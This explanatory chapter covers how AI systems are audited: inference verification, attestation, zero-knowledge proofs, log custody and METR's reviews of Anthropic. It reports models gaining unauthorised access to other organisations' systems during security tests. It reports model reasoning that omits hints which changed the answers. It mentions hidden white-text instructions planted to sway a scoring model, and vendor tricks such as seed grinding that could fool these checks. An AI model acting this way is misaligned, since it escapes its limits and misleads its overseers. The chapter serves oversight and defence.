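The cause is the same rounding that makes training runs hard to repeat. A computer that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down after each addition, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in the result can change which token (a word or part of a word) the model picks, and every later token then builds on a different text. In one experiment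 that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing its top-ranked token, and produced 80 different outputs.

Software that fixes the order of additions removes much of this variation on identical hardware, and the auditor can then require an exact match. Vendors that use several kinds of chip need a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues set one as follows:

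1. The auditor feeds the recorded input and output together through the trusted copy. Because the copy reads the recorded text instead of writing its own, one early difference can't derail the rest.
2. At each position, the copy gives every possible token a score *ℓ*. The auditor adds the random noise *g* that the recorded seed generates, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and finds the token *a* with the highest total.
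3. The auditor compares this total with that of the recorded token *b*: *δ* = (*ℓ*ₐ + *T* · *g*ₐ) − (*ℓ*_b + *T* · *g*_b).
4. The auditor averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on different chips.

If the copy's top choice is "net", with a total of 7.42, and the log has "gross", with a total of 7.40, *δ* is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the total for "gross" is 4.10, *δ* is 3.32, and rounding probably doesn't explain the difference.

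### How well the tolerances work

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs, so most of the evidence comes from a few tokens. With false positives held to 1%, the method separated 4-bit copies from honest runs almost perfectly after about 300 tokens in the best conditions. Detecting a subtler change, rounding the model's working memory instead of its weights, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the payslip agent's answers average ten tokens, the auditor needs about 30 answers to detect the 4-bit copy and up to 500 to detect the subtler change. If the vendor swaps models on only one request in twenty, the average would be diluted and the auditor would need more answers.

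The tolerance also depends on which runs count as honest. Running one model with a second widely used program produced about as much difference from the reference as deliberately reducing its precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline, but once they pooled runs from different chips, the method's standard version could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature on that model. A certificate therefore has to state which weights, software and hardware count as the certified system.

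Other methods compare numbers from inside the model, which takes fewer tokens but requires the vendor to store extra data. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores the positions and values of the largest numbers in the model's last internal layer, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens. It had no false positives or negatives in the reported tests, which covered swapped models, altered prompts and changed precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantization. Their own fingerprint, a random projection of the internal numbers, detected a 4-bit copy after two tokens. *VeriLLM* (2025) also uses internal numbers to distinguish honest runs on different devices from quantized ones. *IMMACULATE* (2026) sets its tolerance by the distance between the observed run and an ideal run at full precision.

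Internal fingerprints have a serious gap, because they show that the certified model processed a text but not that it generated the text. A vendor could write any text it likes, run the certified model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. Requiring fingerprints still removes the usual motive for cheating, because the vendor has to pay to run the certified model anyway, but it doesn't stop a vendor that wants a particular answer.

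Checking a recorded output's tokens against the sampling seed removes most of the doubt about whether the recorded system produced it, provided the vendor didn't choose the seed. Otherwise the vendor could try seeds until the model recommended what the vendor wanted, and that output would pass the check. The auditor also needs the certified weights, so a vendor that keeps them secret has to offer other evidence.

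### Attestation in a grant agency

Attestation relies on the chip's signed hash of the program and data it loaded, rather than on a rerun. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the chip isolates even from the machine's administrator. The signing key can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rules from applicants, who might otherwise write for the model, but an appeals board must be able to check that the agency used them. For each proposal, the environment signs a bundle with the model's output, a timestamp and the relevant hashes. A verifier then checks five things:

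1. The chip's signature is valid and leads back to the manufacturer.
2. The hash of what the chip loaded matches a manifest, published in advance, that lists the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and program.
3. The output in the bundle matches its signed hash, so nobody edited it afterwards.
4. The hash of the proposal matches the file in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than any dispute.

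A vendor that loaded a 4-bit copy of the payslip model would fail the second check. The verifier doesn't need the weights or have to rerun the model.

The five checks don't cover the steps that turn the submitted file into the text that the model reads. Applicants can hide instructions in a proposal, for example in white letters on a white page, so a program outside the protected environment first strips hidden content and logs a hash of the text before and after. The auditor has to repeat that step to confirm that the program removed nothing else. The checks could also miss the bank's conversion error, because if version 3.4 of the code ran before the protected environment, a bundle for an income of €218 could pass all five.

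Attestation also doesn't show that the recorded output was the only one the model produced. If the model's answers vary, an operator could run a proposal ten times and keep the bundle it prefers. Attestation still requires trust in the chip maker, the approved program and whoever keeps the manifest. Bicakci recommends an independent keeper, because an agency that keeps its own manifest could approve the cheaper model. Attackers with enough skill or access may also find flaws in the chips or their firmware that let them forge attestations or read the protected data. Bicakci expects the protection to slow the model down but gives no measurements, and advises each agency to test its own system.

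The manifest has to identify the file that runs, which is often not the file the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that anyone who quantizes a model after the developer has signed it should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, so that others can repeat it and publish whether they got the same file. For one common format, the list has to include a setting for how the software rounds combined operations, and the hash of a calibration file that outsiders couldn't reproduce on the processors tested.

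### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. As with the proofs about training, the vendor publishes a commitment to its weights *W* and then proves a statement about them, in this case that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *x* is the prompt, *r* the random seed and *y* the answer. A verifier who has the commitment, the prompt, the seed and the answer can check the proof without seeing *W*.

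Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. To test whether a matrix *P* is the product of *A* and *B*, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *z* and compare *A*(*Bz*) with *Pz*. If *P* is wrong, the two almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 50 million. Proof systems extend this idea to a whole model by turning each step of its computation into equations and checking random combinations of them.

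The equations need exact whole numbers, so *F* has to be a version of the model that fixes every rounding step, not the ordinary model, whose rounding varies. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another problem with fast proof systems, which keep only remainders after division by a large prime number. With the prime 7, the product 3 × 4 leaves the same remainder as 5, so a cheat could "prove" that 3 × 4 = 5. The system therefore also has to prove that every intermediate value stays below the limit set by the prime.

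Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In April 2026 Bicakci still called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. In November Anthropic published FlashProve, built with researchers from StarkWare and several universities. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's speed on a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Sable, which appeared the same month, works on models with around 30 billion weights. The figures for the older system zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

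| System | Size of the model | Time to prove | Size of the proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

Each of the two new systems runs on a single graphics processor. Ordinary processors are much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of the largest GPT-2 model tested took nearly nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

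Proving still takes far more computation than answering. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times ordinary use, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested, and Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable. If the payslip agent handles 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a day, FlashProve would need about 26 hours on one processor to prove a day's requests, so the bank would need two processors. The proofs would total 188 GB a day, and checking them one after another would take 47 hours. A supervisor could instead pick 300 entries and check their proofs in an hour and a half.

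The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a competitor, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard, but neither mode verifies random sampling. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the point at which the reply stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

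Exactness also reduces accuracy somewhat. On one model, Sable's whole-number version agreed with the ordinary version on the likeliest next token at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, it scored at most 1.7 points lower in tests of knowledge and mathematics. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the vendor has to serve that version, and the certifier has to test it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove unmodified serving instead. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and the argument that the proof hides the model is still incomplete.

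Another kind of proof takes less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to all the intermediate values of a run in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. The check could miss a small change elsewhere in the network, and revealing the path also discloses some of the weights.

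Even an exact proof depends on the verifier program being correct. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to prove FlashProve's protocol correct, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match. The auditor also needs evidence that the commitment belongs to the certified model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the certifier has to be involved when the vendor makes the commitment.

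### When the record includes reasons

The Maltese forensic node was also meant to hold data on how the system turned inputs into outputs. For a scorecard with fixed points, the recorded points are the calculation, so they explain the score exactly. Language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, and many agent logs keep this text. The text counts as faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

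Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the reasoning of 12 models with public weights acknowledged hints that changed their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Across models, the rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to a user's opinion. An earlier study with the same kinds of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

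These percentages are rough because they depend on a judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hints in exam questions are also an artificial influence, though Young cites work that found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

A bank whose wrapper logs only the visible answer would lose much of the evidence in the model's reasoning. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' internal reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint and found that the reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with rates ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. It counted any answer that matched the hint as influenced, though some models may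 have made the same mistake without the hint.

Some researchers argue that reasoning is useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete, and this is true when the text contains an admission. If the payslip agent writes that it ignored overtime because the applicant works for a temp agency, the auditor has something to investigate. But the absence of such a sentence proves little. In one experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

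An auditor can learn more by changing the input. Suppose the agent logs irregular pay as its reason for entering a low income. The auditor changes only the employer's name on the payslip and replays the case with several seeds, because the answer may vary even when the input doesn't. If the income rises consistently, the employer's name influenced it, whatever reason the agent wrote down. This tests only the influences that the auditor thinks of. For simple arithmetic, the bank can avoid the problem by having the agent write a formula that an ordinary program then calculates. The agent may still have left a payment out of the formula for a reason it didn't record.

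None of the three checks on computations can show whether the model's stated reasoning is why it acted as it did, because that reasoning is itself an output. Attestation or a proof can show that the certified model produced the words "irregular pay" on 14 March, but not that irregular pay was why it entered a low income.

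## Who holds the logs and how an audit uses them

An auditor needs the log to replay the payslip agent's answers, and the bank usually holds it. Custody of a log means keeping it and controlling what happens to it, including who can delete entries. Access means the auditor's ability to read the log, run the system and question staff. Custody and access can belong to different parties. For example, the supervisor might have the right to read a log on the bank's servers, or might store an encrypted copy that only the bank can read. The right to publish what the log shows is separate from both.

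An auditor is independent if the audited party can't sway the conclusion through fees, future jobs, personal ties or a threat to end access. Independent auditors rarely get full access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams may see everything, including the training pipeline. Outside auditors usually get partial access, regulators partial or full access, and independent researchers only the system's inputs and outputs.

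### An audit of the loan scorer

Suppose the supervisor sends an auditor to check the bank's decisions for March. The bank claims that an employee reviewed every refusal before the letter went out, that scorer-12 produced every score, and that the alarms worked. Before anyone opens the log, the auditor decides how to judge these claims, such as whether a review counts if the employee had the application open for only three seconds.

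Analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has specified what counts as fair, as Vadlamani and colleagues note. This happened with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in each group.

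The bank could have a similar dispute. If it approves 18% of employees and 12% of self-employed applicants for its largest loans, the 6-percentage-point gap is within its own 10-point limit. But the figures fail the four-fifths rule, because 12% is only two-thirds of 18%. That rule, a US guideline for hiring, treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's as a sign of discrimination. A bank that picks its criterion after seeing the figures will pick the 10-point limit, because it meets that one.

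Next, the auditor inspects the design by following one application from the form to the letter and noting every program that handles it. This shows which records should exist, but it proves nothing about the other 309,999 applications. The auditor also asks who can switch off the wrapper, change a limit or delete an entry. If the same three engineers can do all of this, the auditor needs larger samples and more evidence from outside the bank.

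The auditor then traces a sample of decisions, drawing some from the log and some from the printing firm's list, because only the firm's list can reveal decisions missing from the log. For each case, the auditor compares the application form, the log entry, the review and the letter. At 20 minutes per case, 300 cases take 100 hours. Every mismatch needs an explanation. One letter without a review may be an employee's mistake, but three from one branch on the same afternoon suggest that the review program was down there. The auditor should then check all of that branch's refusals for the day.

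The auditor can replay sample applications through a copy of scorer-12 and repeat the human reviews. An experienced lender from outside the bank could decide 50 refused applications without seeing the bank reviewer's decisions. If the outsider would overturn ten of the refusals and the bank's staff overturned none, the reviews may have been a formality.

To test the alarms, the auditor submits an application from a 79-year-old, makes a test copy of the scorer return 1,040, and leaves a refusal unreviewed for more than 48 hours. The auditor checks not only that each alarm was logged, but also who received it, when they opened it and what they did about it. Some of these tests should run unannounced on the live system. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended.

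Finally, the auditor reports the results, including what the evidence could not decide. Suppose that an employee reviewed 92,200 of March's 93,000 refusals before the letters went out, and that 300 letters went out without a review. The other 500 went out on a day for which the bank lost its review records. The 300 exceptions refute the claim that an employee reviewed every refusal. Counting the 500 as reviewed would reward the bank for losing its records, so the auditor can only say that between 300 and 800 refusals (0.32% to 0.86%) were unreviewed.

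### ISAE 3000 and the two Maltese audits

Malta's auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the subject of the audit, here the bank, from the auditor and the report's users, such as the supervisor. The audit criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which rules out criteria the bank chose because it could meet them.

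The standard offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level Malta required for the forensic node, the auditor states that the bank complied "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise.

If the criteria allow reviews to be missing for up to 0.5% of refusals, the 300 known exceptions are within the tolerance, but the 500 undecided letters could take the bank over it. The auditor would then give a qualified conclusion, which makes an exception for the letters without records. If the lost records covered most of the month, the auditor would decline to give a conclusion. The auditor would give an adverse conclusion if the evidence showed that the claim was wrong in a way that affects the whole.

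ISAE 3000 governs how auditors work but doesn't specify what a good log contains. In Malta, the authority's own control objectives did that. Ellul and colleagues describe two types of audit. A Type 1 audit, usually a system's first, focuses on whether the system functions correctly, which auditors check mainly by comparing its code with the Blueprint. A Type 2 audit renews the earlier assurances using live data and operations from the period under audit. For the loan scorer, a Type 1 audit could establish that the code passes a 79-year-old's application to an employee. Finding 300 unreviewed refusals on a busy Friday would take a Type 2 audit, because the failure is in what staff did rather than in the code, and the forensic node would need to have recorded the reviews.

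The certificate came up for renewal every two years, and each material change required a further audit. The bank would score 7.3 million applications between renewals, so a Type 2 audit depends heavily on the log. The applicant appointed an auditor from those the authority had approved. The authority checked the auditor's competence, received the report and decided whether to issue the certificate, but an auditor who wanted repeat business still had a reason to please the applicant.

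### Four possible custodians

The simplest arrangement is for the bank to keep the log itself, because it already has the data, understands the format and needs the records for its own monitoring.

**A storage firm under contract** has no lending decisions to defend and can refuse deletions that the contract doesn't permit. **The supervisor** could keep the logs itself. Its staff could then search them without warning the bank, and could still do so after the bank had failed. They could also compare banks and notice, for example, that one bank out of twenty never overturns a refusal. In **split custody**, several parties each hold part of the record or part of the key to it.

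| Custodian | Secrecy | Security | Cost | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Nobody new sees the data | The bank can delete or alter the only copy | Lowest | The bank chooses what to hand over |
| Storage firm | The firm's staff may be able to read it | One breach can expose many clients | Regular fees | The firm depends on the bank's business |
| Supervisor | The state holds every applicant's finances | One breach can expose every bank | The public pays for storage and specialists | A supervisor that overlooked a warning in its own store has a reason to hide it |
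| Split | No single party needs to be able to read everything | A thief has to break into more than one place | Extra administration and key management | At least two parties have to collude |

Split custody can use secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The bank encrypts each day's log with a key *k* and stores a copy with a firm. It then picks a random number *a* and computes

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax*.

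The bank keeps *f*(1), the supervisor gets *f*(2) and a notary gets *f*(3). If the key *k* is 7 and *a* is 5, then *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* and the shares are 12, 17 and 22. The supervisor and the notary can subtract their shares to find *a* = 22 − 17 = 5, and then *k* = 17 − 2 × 5 = 7. Any two shares are enough to find the key, but a single share is consistent with every possible key. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing.) The bank therefore can't block an audit, and the supervisor can't browse applicants' finances without the bank or the notary.

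The method assumes that the bank encrypted the real log and handed out correct shares. The supervisor and the notary should therefore open the log from a random day every month, or they may discover during a dispute that the data they stored is useless.

Dividing the log by field is simpler than secret sharing. The bank keeps the full records, and the supervisor receives the daily checkpoint and a short line for each application with its number, model version, cut-off, score and review. At 100 bytes each, these lines total 1 MB a day. The supervisor could count unreviewed refusals without knowing anyone's name or income, and could ask for the full records of suspicious cases. For a bank under regular supervision, this probably gives most of the benefit of secret sharing with much less that can go wrong.

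### Cruise and Tesla

In both crashes below, the operator had detailed records, but it was hard to get the operator to hand them over. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

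Cruise held the video, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company first showed it footage only up to the initial stop. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the first meeting. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that poor internet connections had interfered when staff tried to play the video to regulators, and that the staff had not pointed out the dragging. The full video showed what the taxi had done. In 2024 Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to the federal road safety agency that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

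Benavides v. Tesla concerned a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), summarising the news site Electrek's account of the trial transcripts, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy, leaving only Tesla with access.

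After a crash involving a Tesla, a police investigator asked the company for evidence. He later testified that a Tesla lawyer had told him what to put in the request. The police received call logs and the owner's manual, but no crash data. When they took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, technicians said the data were corrupted, and Tesla later told the plaintiffs that the data didn't exist. Forensic experts then examined the computer and found traces showing that the car had created and uploaded the crash data file. Tesla admitted having it. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, the data showed that Autopilot was on and the driver's hands were off the wheel. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable and ordered it to pay over $200 million.

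The traces in the car's computer happened to serve as a second record. The car could have sent a copy of the data to an independent store when it sent the data to Tesla. Even a hash would have made it hard to claim that the file didn't exist, although nobody could have reconstructed the crash from it. For Cruise's regulators, a better right of access might have been enough, because a regulator that receives the complete file doesn't have to rely on a video call or on what the company's staff choose to mention.

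### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic holds the records of how its models behave. The public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's monitoring of internal use, but Anthropic removed some material before publication. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, received the internal version. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But unpublished examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

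Reading the withheld examples answered METR's question, but outsiders still have to trust METR's account. METR also depended on Anthropic's choice of examples, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the internal report and couldn't check whether its examples were typical. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

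A custodian can also miss incidents without meaning to hide them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models read and did, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company found only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. METR's involvement helped before it had read any of the missed transcripts, because preparing the files made Anthropic look again.

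METR had far more access for two documents published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

More access came with more redaction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

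*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matched Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which was just below 2, but readers of the public version could not tell how close it was. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

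Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions, but it doesn't address Gyges's point about authority.

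In October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared this kind of arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fails on the point Gyges raises, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

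### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | Limited | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
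| AAL-2 | Relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | More non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and covers the full range of systems and processes | Deeper than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | The deepest | Not yet feasible |

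An auditor's access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of the company's computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. The amount of access depends on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise or analyse data that the company can't share directly, but the auditor would then have to trust that system too.

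The levels are meant for AI developers, but the bank example also illustrates the gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4. An auditor with full access to the bank's files need not rely on the bank's statements about the review rule. To rule out material deception, the auditor would also need independent evidence for every way a score can affect an applicant, including the branch spreadsheet.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They leave open how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine, and call for urgent work on alternatives. A supervisor could remove the direct financial link between a bank and its auditor by appointing the auditor and paying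 it from a levy on all banks.

The proposal would also attach conditions to every finding, and a finding would lapse when its conditions no longer held. For the bank, an opinion on scorer-12 would expire when scorer-13 went live, even if the certificate had a year left.
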